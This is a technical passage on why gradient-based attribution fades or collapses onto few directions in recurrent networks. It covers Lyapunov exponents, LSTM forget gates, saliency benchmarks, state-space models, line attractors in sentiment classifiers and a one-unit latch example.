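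Stronger weights worsen the collapse because they push more units into the flat parts of tanh, which makes the lowest exponents very negative. A leak, which lets each unit keep part of its old value at every step, prevents this. With strong random input, gradients in a leaky network can also vanish without collapsing. The saturated units contribute almost nothing to the Jacobian, so only the leak remains and all the exponents move towards the same negative value. Each Jacobian is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so it shrinks every query's gradient about equally and barely changes the angles between them.

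A fully collapsed gradient can still look complex. In the random networks, small changes end up in the direction in which they grow fastest, which involves about a third of the units at any moment. The gradient's limiting direction may differ, but if it is equally spread out, a collapsed attribution will look like a detailed pattern over hundreds of units.

Training can produce a network whose attributions rightly collapse onto a single direction. The same paper describes a chaotic network of 200 units that learned to produce a sine wave without input. After training, the largest exponent was zero and all the others were negative, so the only lasting effect of a small change to the early state is to shift the wave slightly earlier or later. Every output depends on the early state only through that shift, so all queries should get the same attribution direction.

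Gaussian weights may not describe real circuits well. Measurements of mammalian cortex find a heavy-tailed distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) models this with a family of distributions whose parameter $\alpha$ equals 2 for Gaussian weights and falls as the tails get heavier. For infinitely large heavy-tailed tanh networks, theory predicts chaos at any gain. But simulated networks of 1,000 to 10,000 units became chaotic only above a certain gain, which falls slowly with network size. Their largest Lyapunov exponent also rose more gradually with gain than in Gaussian networks, so they stayed near the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains.

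This robustness comes with fewer slow directions. At the gain where the largest exponent first passed zero, heavy-tailed networks of 1,000 units had fewer other exponents near zero than Gaussian ones. Since the largest exponents were about equal there, most of the differences $\lambda_1-\lambda_m$ must be larger in the heavy-tailed networks, and their Jacobian products should lose directions sooner. The effect on attribution is a prediction, because the experiments used untrained networks and did not measure attributions.

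The paper's main result, a lower Lyapunov dimension, is weaker evidence for collapse than the Lyapunov spectrum itself. The dimension is roughly the number of exponents one can add, starting from the largest, before the sum turns negative. Adding the same constant to every exponent would change the dimension but not the ratios between singular values.

### What stability and chaos guarantee

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved two theorems about the size of these products in standard, common gated and piecewise-linear recurrent networks.

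By the first theorem, if a network settles to a stable fixed point or cycle, the Jacobian product from an early state to a late one vanishes exponentially. For a cycle of $k$ steps, the proof multiplies the $k$ Jacobians around the cycle into one matrix $M$. Going round the cycle $j$ times gives $M^j$, which shrinks to zero because stability means that all eigenvalues of $M$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value. A trajectory that approaches the cycle has the same negative largest Lyapunov exponent, so its product vanishes too. Parameter gradients stay bounded on the cycle itself because they are sums whose terms shrink geometrically.

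The second theorem shows that in a network with a chaotic attractor, the product of Jacobians grows exponentially for almost every starting state that leads to the attractor. Chaos requires the largest Lyapunov exponent to be positive, and that exponent is defined as the growth rate of the product's norm. Oseledets' theorem extends the result from the attractor to almost all starting states around it. Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that parameter gradients diverge as well, but their proof shows only that one term of the sum grows without bound. It does not rule out that the other terms cancel it. Attribution to an earlier state avoids this problem because it involves only one product.

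A third result covers motion that combines several rhythms and never exactly repeats. Products can grow or shrink there, but more slowly than exponentially.

All these results concern $\sigma_1$, the norm of the product, and not $\sigma_2$. A network that spirals into a fixed point can have a Jacobian equal to 0.9 times a rotation. Its gradients vanish as the first theorem requires, but perpendicular queries still have perpendicular gradients after any number of steps. The two-memory network satisfies the same theorem, yet its gradients collapse. Chaotic networks also differ in whether their gradients collapse. If the largest exponent is 0.1 and the next is $-0.1$, the ratio of their gains reaches 485 million after 100 steps. If the top two exponents are both 0.1, gradients explode without necessarily collapsing onto one direction.

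### How far an exploding gradient reaches

An exploding gradient is still the exact derivative, but the changes whose effects it approximates well become smaller with every step.

Suppose the largest exponent is 0.1 per step and the network's values normally vary by about 1. A change of size $\delta$ along a growing direction reaches size 1 after about

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda_1}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

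steps. With $\delta = 0.01$ this takes 46 steps. The linear approximation fails at around that point, since the real difference can't keep growing. After 200 steps, the derivative predicts that the change of 0.01 will move the state by almost 5 million, although tanh keeps every unit between $-1$ and 1. Much smaller changes do not help much. Dividing the change by 10,000 extends the range by only 92 steps. A change of 0.5, closer in scale to replacing an input altogether, exhausts it in 7.

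Past this range, the gradient can no longer rank earlier inputs by the effect of actually changing them. It scores changes along $v_1$ highest, but once two trajectories have fully separated, their difference is about as large as the network's normal fluctuations, whichever change started it, and its sign at any given moment is effectively arbitrary. This failure comes from the size of the change, so it would remain even if several exponents were equal and the gradients had not collapsed.

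Mikhaeil and colleagues measure predictability by the time a small difference takes to double, $\log 2/\lambda_1$. They estimated the exponent $\lambda_1$ to be about 0.017 for temperature records from a weather station in Jena, which gives a doubling time of about 41 steps.

### What chaotic physics differentiates instead

Engineers who simulate turbulent flow have the same difficulty when they want to know how a design change affects drag or heat. Most of their solutions estimate the effect on the output's average over a long time instead of its value at one moment.

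The simplest approach, known as the ensemble adjoint, runs the ordinary backward pass over many short windows and averages the resulting gradients. Over one Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda_1$, the leading gain grows only by a factor of about $e$. The averaged gradient estimates how a parameter affects the long-run average, but not how the state before a window affected an event after it, because each window leaves out everything earlier. Longer windows include more delayed effects, but their gradients grow exponentially and become harder to average.

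Ni (2022), in *Backpropagation in Hyperbolic Chaos via Adjoint Shadowing*, takes a different approach and looks for a solution of the backward equation that never explodes. A state that doubles at every step shows how this is possible. To differentiate the sum of its values, ordinary backpropagation starts from zero at the end and repeatedly applies

$$\nu_t = 2\nu_{t+1} + 1 ,$$

which gives 1, 3, 7 and, after 10 steps, 1,023. But the same equation has one solution that stays bounded, $\nu_t=-1$ at every step. It describes a comparison between trajectories with different starting points. If a parameter adds a small amount $\delta$ at each step, a trajectory that starts $\delta$ lower stays exactly $\delta$ lower, because doubling turns the difference into $-2\delta$ and the parameter adds $\delta$ back.

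In a system with both growing and shrinking directions, Ni splits the derivative of the output into two corresponding parts. The part along the shrinking directions is carried back from later steps and shrinks along the way, as in ordinary backpropagation. The part along the growing directions would explode if carried backward, so Ni carries it forward from earlier steps, with a minus sign, and it shrinks too. The result is the only bounded solution, and it gives one component of the parameter's effect on the long-run average. A separate term accounts for how changing the parameter alters the statistics along the growing directions. The first component alone can be a good approximation when few directions grow. Ni reports a useful result for a fluid simulation with a million variables, using about as much computation as the simulation itself.

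Thakur and Nadarajah (2025), in *A Stabilized March Approach to Adjoint-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Flows*, find the bounded solution with less computation than earlier methods, which solved a large least-squares problem. The stabilized march uses QR decompositions to follow the growing directions, then chooses the values at the ends of the run so that the solution stays bounded. This leaves a triangular system of equations, which can be solved in one pass. The error in the average's derivative shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided that the growing and shrinking directions stay clearly separated throughout. The method also assumes that the nearby comparison trajectory is typical of the changed system, which is not always true.

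These techniques work for parameters because a parameter acts at every step, but they cannot score an early input in the same way. Thakur and Nadarajah assume that the long-run average does not depend on the starting state, so its derivative with respect to that state is zero. A user who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer at step 500 would learn only how its weights affect its average behaviour.

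State estimation is closer to the attribution problem because it can differentiate a single run with respect to its own initial state. In *Degree-of-Freedom and Optimization-Dynamic Effects on the Observability of Kuramoto–Sivashinsky Systems*, Frank, Pughe-Sanford and Grauer (2025) reconstruct one chaotic trajectory from a few sensor readings. They guess the initial state, simulate forward, backpropagate the mismatch between the simulation and the readings to that state, and improve the guess.

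Their smallest system has 64 grid values, but its long-run motion lies on an 8-dimensional surface. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.05, which gives a Lyapunov time of 20. According to their theory, 8 measurements suffice when the first guess is very good, and 17 suffice from any starting point on the surface. Recovery from so few measurements requires sensors whose gradients point in enough different directions, since identical gradients would constrain only one of the 8 dimensions. Successful reconstruction is evidence that gradients over a finite window have not collapsed completely, even in a chaotic system. The remaining difficulties came mostly from vanishing gradients and the curvature of the mismatch function, rather than from false solutions.

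### Repairing the gradient by changing the network

Flossing changes the weights, so any attribution computed afterwards describes a different network from the one the user asked about. Engelken's results suggest that the difference can be large. When flossing continued throughout training, accuracy fell almost to chance after every flossing episode and then recovered, but never reached 100%. Engelken suspects a trade-off, because carrying signals over long delays requires exponents near zero, while a nonlinear task requires some units to work where the slope of tanh is below 1.

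The objection does not apply to a developer who uses gradient flossing during training and then deploys the network, since the attributions explain the network in use. The experiments also remain evidence about the mechanism, because Engelken changed the exponents and the condition number changed as the formula predicts. Penalizing the size of the recurrent matrix or of single-step Jacobians did not improve training in the same way, which fits the earlier point that individual steps do not determine how their product behaves.

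The training method of Mikhaeil and colleagues has a different limitation. It uses teacher forcing, which replaces the network's state at regular intervals with one computed from the observed data, and the gradient stops at each replacement. The best interval was close to the doubling time. For an LSTM learning the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaos, 30 steps worked well, while 5 were too few and 200 too many. Clipping the gradients did much worse, as did cutting the sequence into windows of the same length without correcting the state, so the benefit came from the correction and not just the shorter gradient.

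Teacher forcing is used only during training, so if the trained network is chaotic, its gradients explode again, by the second theorem. Keeping the corrections during attribution would prevent the explosion by cutting the gradient path, but every input before the last correction would then get a score of exactly zero.

Explaining an existing network requires leaving its weights and trajectory unchanged. The QR procedure does this and shows how many gradient directions remain non-negligible on a given run. Rerunning the network with a realistic change to an earlier input then shows whether the gradient still predicts the change in output.

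## Gated networks classifying long time series

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) found that an LSTM's saliency maps highlighted only the last few steps of a sequence. They called this vanishing saliency. It occurred even though an LSTM's memory cells can carry gradients over many steps without shrinking them much, which should make the network a good candidate for long-range attribution. Some of the maps that left earlier steps blank turn out to be correct.

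### A box hidden in noise

Ismail and colleagues used synthetic datasets in which each example is a grid of 100 time steps by 100 features, filled with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and variance 1. To encode the class, they added 1 to every cell in a box for positive examples and subtracted 1 for negative ones. The box covers roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30, depending on the dataset. They trained networks on each dataset and compared the networks' saliency maps with the known box.

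They also tested a modified LSTM with input-cell attention. At each step, this network receives a weighted average of all the inputs so far instead of only the current one:

$$\bar{x}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, x_s .$$

A small trained network computes the weights $a_{t,s}$, which connect the last step directly to every earlier input. A gradient can flow through these connections instead of going back through the whole recurrence.

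The table gives two scores for each saliency map. Overlap is the weighted Jaccard similarity, the sum of the smaller of two values in each cell divided by the sum of the larger, so identical maps score 1. Distance is the sum of the differences between the map and a reference that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, divided by the number of cells in the box, so a blank map has a distance of 1.

| Box | Network | Accuracy | Overlap | Distance |
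|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Plain LSTM | 53.4% | 0.000 | 1.006 |
| Early | With input-cell attention | 100% | 0.103 | 0.914 |
| Middle | Plain LSTM | 98.6% | 0.000 | 1.003 |
| Middle | With input-cell attention | 100% | 0.124 | 0.891 |
| Late | Plain LSTM | 100% | 0.019 | 0.985 |
| Late | With input-cell attention | 100% | 0.110 | 0.903 |

Input-cell attention does better in every case, but its maps are only about a tenth closer to the reference than a blank map is. Both scores depend on the size of the saliency values as well as their location. A map with a value of 0.0004 in every cell of the box and zero elsewhere would locate the box perfectly but still get an overlap of 0.000.

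One can separate size from location by combining the scores. Let $p$ be the total saliency inside the box and $q$ the total outside, both divided by the number of cells in the box. If no value inside the box exceeds 1, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{p}{1+q}, \qquad \text{distance} = 1 + q - p .$$

With the late box, this puts roughly 80% of the plain LSTM's saliency inside the box, not far below the 88% for input-cell attention. The plain LSTM's much lower overlap is mostly due to size. With the middle box, at most about 15% of its saliency is inside the box. These percentages rest on the assumption that the overlap compares the map with the known box, as the paper's description implies, although its printed formula uses the noisy sample. Even without that assumption, the distances show that the plain LSTM has more saliency outside the middle box than inside it.

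### Which blank maps are wrong?

The network classified only 53.4% of the early-box examples correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so it had hardly learned to use the box. Although the early-box map looks like the worst failure, a map that highlighted the box would have described the data rather than the network.

*The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) helps to explain this failure. A gated network has to learn when to keep its memory, and the gradients it learns from pass through the same long product. Fan et al. trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to report whether two symbols at opposite ends of a 100-step sequence were equal, but it stayed near chance on new sequences. When 40% of the training sequences had both symbols in the last ten steps, another GRU reached 100% accuracy on the long-range version after about 60 passes through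 the data.

The largest gradients recorded at early steps during training were about $10^{-12}$ in the failed run and between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ in the successful one. So the size of a gated network's early gradient at 100 steps depends on whether the network has learned to remember. However, these are gradients of the training loss rather than of a class score, and Fan and colleagues do not show that the stronger gradients caused the success.

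Distance may not be the only reason the plain LSTM failed to learn. It also scored 49.1% on a dataset in which the box's position varied between examples. If some of those boxes were late, the network should have classified at least those correctly. A bidirectional LSTM, which also reads the sequence backwards, scored only 50.7% with early boxes. This would make sense if the classifier used only the output at the last step, where the backward pass has processed just one input.

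The middle-box result, in which the saliency map puts most of its total outside the box, is harder to justify. The network is 98.6% accurate, so it must have carried information from the box through about 30 steps of pure noise. We can also work out how two interventions would affect its answers without running them. Subtracting 2 from every cell in the box makes a positive example look exactly like a negative one, so if the classes are equally common, this must change the network's answer at least 97% of the time. Replacing all the noise outside the box with fresh noise can change the answer at most 3% of the time.

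The derivative may still be correct. The evidence is spread over many cells, so a small change to any one of them may hardly matter, even though changing them all reverses the answer. Bengio and colleagues argued that a network that stores its decision robustly will also resist small changes. The small effect of changing a cell slightly therefore does not show that the cell held no evidence.

Some networks with short gradient paths also produced poor maps. An LSTM with max pooling, which takes each unit's largest value over all time steps before classifying, was 99.9% accurate with early boxes, but its overlap was only 0.002. Mean pooling, which averages the values instead, reached the same accuracy with an overlap of 0.007. Max pooling sends the gradient for each unit only to the step where that unit was largest, which could leave most of the box blank. This explanation does not apply to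 mean pooling, which connects the output to every step with equal weight. Small derivatives within the steps, for example from saturated units, may be part of the explanation.

None of this tests directional collapse, because Ismail and colleagues measured where saliency falls but did not compare gradients for different queries. A two-class task would also be a poor setting for that comparison. If the query is a class probability, the two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites in any network. Taking absolute values then makes the two saliency maps identical, whatever the Jacobian product is.

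### Brain scans with an uninformative ending

Ismail and colleagues ran a more realistic test on functional MRI scans from the Human Connectome Project, which track activity in 360 brain regions while people perform different tasks. They trained a network to distinguish a gambling task from a working-memory task, using 38 time steps recorded during the task followed by 10 recorded at rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the last 10 steps contained no usable evidence about the task.

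The rest period makes up 21% of each sequence but contained more than 70% of the plain LSTM's top tenth of salient features. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the features that the input-cell attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. Removing those same features lowered the attention network's own accuracy by 9.5%.

The most useful comparison is between 2% and 6%, because both figures concern the plain LSTM. The inputs that another network's saliency ranked highest mattered more to this LSTM than those its own saliency ranked highest. This is evidence that the LSTM's own saliency ranking is unfaithful, whereas the 9.5% figure describes a different network. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the unusual inputs that removing features creates, rather than from the missing evidence.

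Like gradient flossing, input-cell attention changes the network, so it cannot be used to explain an existing one. It also needs to act throughout the sequence. When Ismail and colleagues added it only to the last 10 steps, saliency reached further back than in the plain LSTM but still faded. A direct connection carries little gradient if its attention weight is tiny.

### How the forget gate controls the decay

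To see why saliency fades in an LSTM, one has to follow both parts of its state, the hidden state $h_t$ and the memory cell $m_t$. With $\odot$ for multiplication unit by unit, the update is

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde m_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t) .$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde m_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network. All three gates lie between 0 and 1. The gates and the candidate depend on the current input and on $h_{t-1}$.

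Write $F_t = \mathrm{diag}(f_t)$ and $D_t = \mathrm{diag}(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 m_t))$. Let $K_t$ be the derivative of $m_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$, and let $O_t$ be the effect of $h_{t-1}$ on $h_t$ through the output gate. The Jacobian of the joint state $(h_t, m_t)$ is then

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} O_t + D_t K_t & D_t F_t \\ K_t & F_t \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the weights from the hidden state back into the gates and the candidate are small, $K_t$ and $O_t$ are close to zero. Multiplying the remaining blocks over $T$ steps gives

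$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & D_T F_T \cdots F_1 \\ 0 & F_T \cdots F_1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

For a query $c^\top h_T$, the gradient with respect to unit $j$ of the starting memory is therefore

$$c_j\; o_{T,j}\,\big(1-\tanh^2 m_{T,j}\big) \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_{t,j} .$$

The forget gate scales the gradient at every step, while the output gate and the slope of tanh scale it only once, at the readout. Over 50 steps, a forget gate of 0.99 keeps 61% of the gradient, a gate of 0.9 keeps 0.5%, and a gate of 0.5 keeps a fraction of about $10^{-15}$. Gates often start near 0.5 before training, so an untrained network loses long-range gradients quickly.

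Ismail and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the forget gate, but they differentiate $h_t$ only with respect to $h_{t-1}$. This omits the path through the memory cell, which is the LSTM's main route for long-range gradients. Their calculation gives a factor of $o_t(1-\tanh^2 m_t) f_t$ per step, so the output factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2 m_t)$ is applied at every step. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a tanh slope of 0.8, the product after 50 steps is about $10^{-20}$. Following the memory cell applies the output factor only once and gives 0.24.

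As in the two-memory network, collapse depends on how much the gains differ between units. Here, a unit's gain is the product of its forget gates. If these products and the final output factors are the same for every unit, gradients shrink without collapsing onto a few directions.

### Channels that fade separately

The LSTM formula needs an approximation because its units influence each other through the gates. In a diagonal linear recurrence, the units (usually called channels) do not mix at all. Zucchet and Orvieto, in *Recurrent neural networks*, study the version

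$$h_t = \lambda \odot h_{t-1} + x_t ,$$

in which each channel has its own fixed decay $\lambda_i$. Several state-space models, a family of recurrent networks designed for long sequences, use this form. The Jacobian product is exactly $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1^T, \dots, \lambda_d^T)$, so one can read the number of surviving directions from the decays.

Over 1,000 steps, a channel keeps at least a thousandth of the largest gain if its decay is at least 0.9931 times the slowest channel's. If 1,000 channels have decays spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, about 690 of them meet this condition. The estimate for a random tanh network of the same size was 14. Many queries can therefore keep distinct gradients over a long span if enough channels have similar, slow decays. The architecture does not guarantee this, because training might leave only one channel with a decay near 1.

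Long memories are also harder to train, even when gradients with respect to earlier states never explode. The same $\lambda_i$ acts at every step, so a small change to it accumulates. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, Zucchet and Orvieto calculate that the mean squared derivative of the state with respect to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3} .$$

This rises from about 264 at $\lambda = 0.9$ to about 251,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The derivative with respect to an earlier state is $\lambda^T$, which stays below 1. A network can therefore be hard to train but easy to attribute, at least as far as gradient size is concerned.

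Zucchet and Orvieto argue that LSTMs and GRUs tend towards diagonal behaviour because the hidden state affects their gates only indirectly. They found this behaviour in GRUs at the start of training, but it may not hold for trained weights. Mamba, a more recent state-space model, makes the decays depend on the input but keeps the Jacobian of its recurrence diagonal. So does minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates don't depend on the hidden state. Each channel's gain in these models is a product of changing gate values, so the gradient directions that survive can differ between sequences.

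Diagonal Jacobians did not guarantee long-range learning in Fan and colleagues' experiments. When the evidence was only at the two ends of the sequence, minGRU's accuracy fell towards chance as sequences grew longer, while Mamba's stayed above 80% on average. Adding examples with nearby symbols raised minGRU's accuracy to 100% at every length tested. Fan and colleagues report Mamba's accuracy but no saliency maps for it, so its better learning does not show that its attributions are more faithful. Real models also stack several layers and mix channels between them, so the whole network's Jacobian is not diagonal.

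### Measuring how many directions gates preserve

*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) comes closer to measuring collapse in trained gated networks. It compares a plain recurrent network, a network with one gate shared by all units, and a network with a separate gate for each unit on five tasks, including adding marked numbers and predicting a noisy series. For each time span, Livi computed the ratio of the largest singular value of the Jacobian product to the tenth largest, and the top ten's share of the sum of squared singular values.

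On every task, the ratio rose steeply with the span and the share approached 1, so gates did not prevent the loss of directions. The plain network often had the largest ratio over long spans, mainly because its smaller singular values had collapsed. However, it was trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while the gated networks used ordinary gradient descent, so the gates may not explain the whole difference. Because the share can be near 1 with up to ten useful directions, these results show that the gradients are low-dimensional, but not that they follow a single pattern for all queries.

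The weight gradients gave the opposite ranking. On the task of summing delayed inputs, their ratio was 349 with a shared gate, 463 with separate gates and only 7.8 in the plain network. Gated networks can therefore have more concentrated weight gradients than plain networks even when their Jacobian products are less concentrated. Attribution to earlier states depends on the Jacobian products, so measuring weight gradients is a poor substitute for measuring those products directly.

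Livi approximates how gradients shrink with distance by multiplying the values of a gate $g$ and treating the remaining matrices as a correction. In these networks $g$ sets how much of the state is replaced, so $1-g$ is the part that remains. With $g = 0.01$, the retained part of the state still passes on 37% of a small change after 100 steps, but the product of the gates is $10^{-200}$, so the correction has to account for nearly all of the gradient that remains. Livi also fitted an exponent to match the measured decay, and it ranged from about 0.23 to 2.17 across the three kinds of gating. The fits were close, but they do not make the product of update gates a reliable estimate of how much gradient remains.

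A later paper asks how far back a network can learn from a limited number of training sequences. Livi (2026), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines the learnability window as the longest delay at which a signal in the training gradients still stands out from noise. If $f(\ell)$ is the total strength of the learning signal at delay $\ell$, the number of sequences needed grows as

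$$N(\ell) \propto f(\ell)^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1} .$$

The noise parameter $\alpha$ is 2 for Gaussian noise and smaller when extreme values are more common. If the signal falls by a tenth with each extra step of delay, doubling the number of sequences extends the window by only about 3.3 steps with Gaussian noise and 2.2 steps when $\alpha = 1.5$. Making the signal decay more slowly helps much more than adding data.

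This may be another reason why networks fail to learn from early evidence, but the window does not limit attribution. An attribution differentiates one trained network on one input, so there is no sampling noise to obscure a small derivative. The signal strength $f(\ell)$ also sums contributions from all the units, so it does not show whether they point in one direction or many.

### Rescaling without turning

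Since vanishing saliency is a problem of size, an obvious remedy is to enlarge the backward signal whenever it becomes too small. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of a query with respect to the state at step $t$. One can give it a fixed length at every step:

$$\hat g_{t-1} = \frac{J_t^\top \hat g_t}{|J_t^\top \hat g_t|} .$$

Like clipping, this changes the vector's length but not its direction, so gradients that have collapsed onto one direction stay collapsed.

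Rescaling can make a faint map readable and keep numbers from becoming too small for the computer to store. For the middle box, it might show that the LSTM's scores are highest for the right features within each step. But it makes early and late steps impossible to compare, because every step gets a vector of the same length. Recording the scaling factors solves this, but using them to compare steps brings back the original faint scores. A method that recovered directions the product has suppressed would have to scale some directions more than others, and the result would no longer be the gradient multiplied by a single number.

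## Networks that store a running total or a single bit

If a network keeps only one quantity from its past, collapse onto one direction is the right result. Some trained networks come close to keeping only one. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. These networks mostly keep a running total of good and bad words, and the leading direction of the gradient describes that total well. A single yes-or-no fact is also one quantity, but the gradient of a network that stores it may not reveal it at all.

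### Adding up a review word by word

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

They first looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update $F$ leaves almost unchanged when there is no input. Starting from states the network had visited on real reviews, they adjusted the state $h$ to minimize

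$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,|h - F(h, 0)|^2 ,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. They kept about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. These points lay along a one-dimensional curve that ran roughly parallel to the readout weights, so moving along the curve changes the predicted sentiment.

The next step was to approximate the network near each fixed point $h^*$ by a linear one:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + G\,x_t ,$$

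where $J$ and $G$ are the derivatives of the update with respect to the state and the input. Let $\lambda_a$ be the eigenvalues of $J$, with right eigenvectors $r_a$ and left eigenvectors $\ell_a$. A word $x$ with $k$ more words after it then changes the final state by

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a^\top G x) .$$

Each term is a mode. The factor $\ell_a^\top G x$ is the amount of the word that enters the mode, $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction that survives to the end, and $r_a$ is the direction in which it appears in the final state. If $\lambda_1$ is close to 1 and the others are smaller, a distant word leaves only $r_1(\ell_1^\top G x)$, which hardly depends on the word's position. The network then keeps a running total of these contributions, and the curve of fixed points is an approximate line attractor. After a disturbance, the state quickly returns to the curve and stays at the point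 where it lands.

The time constant $\tau = 1/\big|\log|\lambda|\big|$ expresses an eigenvalue as a memory span, the number of tokens over which a mode shrinks to 37% of its size. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999. The next two had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest faded faster. For comparison, an average Yelp review has about 175 words.

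In this approximation, the gradient of a query $c$ with respect to a distant word is $G^\top \ell_1\,(r_1^\top c)$. Its direction does not depend on the query, so it has collapsed. Multiplying the gradient by the word gives the explanation a user would want, which is the amount the word added to the total, scaled by how strongly the query depends on that total.

The collapse is far from complete within a typical review, though. Over 175 tokens, the slowest mode keeps 84% of its content and the next two keep 17%, a ratio of about 5. The ratio would take roughly 770 tokens to reach 1,000. The scores of early words can therefore include contributions from other modes if the output depends on those modes.

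### Checking the running total

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested several predictions of this account. When they ran the network without input, the state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. They computed $\ell_1^\top G x$ for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At all the fixed points, positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. The vector $r_1$ lined up with the curve of fixed points much better than random directions did.

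The linear approximation predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. Those errors built up over a review, and a fully linearized LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it uses the Jacobians from the network's actual run.

These checks support the mechanism, but they don't compare attribution scores with the effects of changing words. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports some relevant interventions on a GRU. Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered accuracy by only about 4%, as expected if the network mostly adds up words regardless of order. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review lowered test accuracy by just 0.05%, so the total persists through a long stretch without input.

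### Words that change how later words count

The 4% is roughly the GRU's whole advantage over a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and ignores order. A running total of fixed word values can't distinguish "not bad" from "bad" followed later by an unrelated "not".

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied such phrases with a toy language. Its ordinary words have values from $-2$ ("awful") to 2 ("awesome"). The word "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the signs of the next four words' values. They trained a GRU to report the running total after every word of a 50-word review.

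The GRU formed a line attractor again, but the two modifiers pushed its state away from the line instead of along it. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not". During those steps, the network responded differently to incoming words. Removing a single very fast mode from the state eliminated the effect of "extremely" on the next word, and removing one pair of modes eliminated the effect of "not", even with three filler words in between.

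The GRU trained on Yelp reviews used a similar mechanism. To find its modifiers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next word. Words such as "not", "never" and "definitely" had large effects. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where the modifiers pushed the state. Their effects decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so about 2% and 10% remain after ten tokens.

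Removing the modifier directions from the state at every step lowered accuracy to about the level the network had reached with shuffled words, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Part of the network's accuracy therefore depends on modes that last only a few tokens, which the analysis of the slowest mode leaves out.

It would be wrong to conclude that gradient attribution must also miss them. A simplified version of the toy task shows why. Let $s$ be the running total, $v_t$ the value of the current word, and $m$ a modifier that equals 1 just after "extremely" and otherwise 0:

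$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v_t .$$

Since the modifier lasts only one step, the Jacobian of $(s, m)$ is

$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & v_t \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 1 and 0 for every word. With no input, $v_t = 0$ and the modifier has no effect on the total. If the next word is "awful", the gradient of the final total with respect to the state after "extremely" is $(1, -2)$. The modifier has the larger score even though it disappears after one step, because "awful" has already transferred its effect to the total. The fixed-point analysis misses this because it sets the input to zero, whereas the gradient for an actual review depends on the words in it.

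Dividing credit between words is harder. "Extremely awful" adds $-4$ to the total, but gradient times input gives $-4$ to "awful" and $-2$ to "extremely", which sum to $-6$. Each score is the correct effect of removing that word alone. Integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives $-3$ and $-1$, which sum to $-4$ but don't match those effects. Neither problem comes from a long Jacobian product, since the words are next to each other.

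Word position has smaller effects in the Yelp network. Its learned starting state acts much like the word "extremely", so the first words count more. Words near the end also count more, through two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. A saliency map that gives more weight to the last words of a review is therefore partly right for this network, unlike the LSTM maps that gave more weight to the rest period in brain scans.

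### A latch with one unit

A line attractor can store any value along a range. To store a yes-or-no fact, a network can instead settle into one of two stable states. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a single unit that feeds back to itself:

$$z_t = \tanh(w z_{t-1} + x_t) .$$

When $w$ is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states of equal size and opposite sign. For $w = 2$ they are approximately 0.958 and $-0.958$.

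Suppose the unit starts at zero, the first input is 0.5 and all later inputs are zero. The state rises to 0.462, 0.728 and 0.897, then levels off at 0.958. The derivative of the state after $T$ steps with respect to the first input is

$$\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial x_1} = (1 - z_1^2)\prod_{t=2}^{T} 2\,(1 - z_t^2) .$$

Near the stable state, each factor in the product is about 0.17. The table compares the effect this derivative predicts with the actual effect of changing the first input from 0.5 to $-0.5$.

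| Steps | Gradient | Predicted change in output | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.011 | −0.011 | −1.91 |
| 10 | 0.0000014 | −0.0000014 | −1.92 |
| 20 | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ | $-2 \times 10^{-14}$ | −1.92 |
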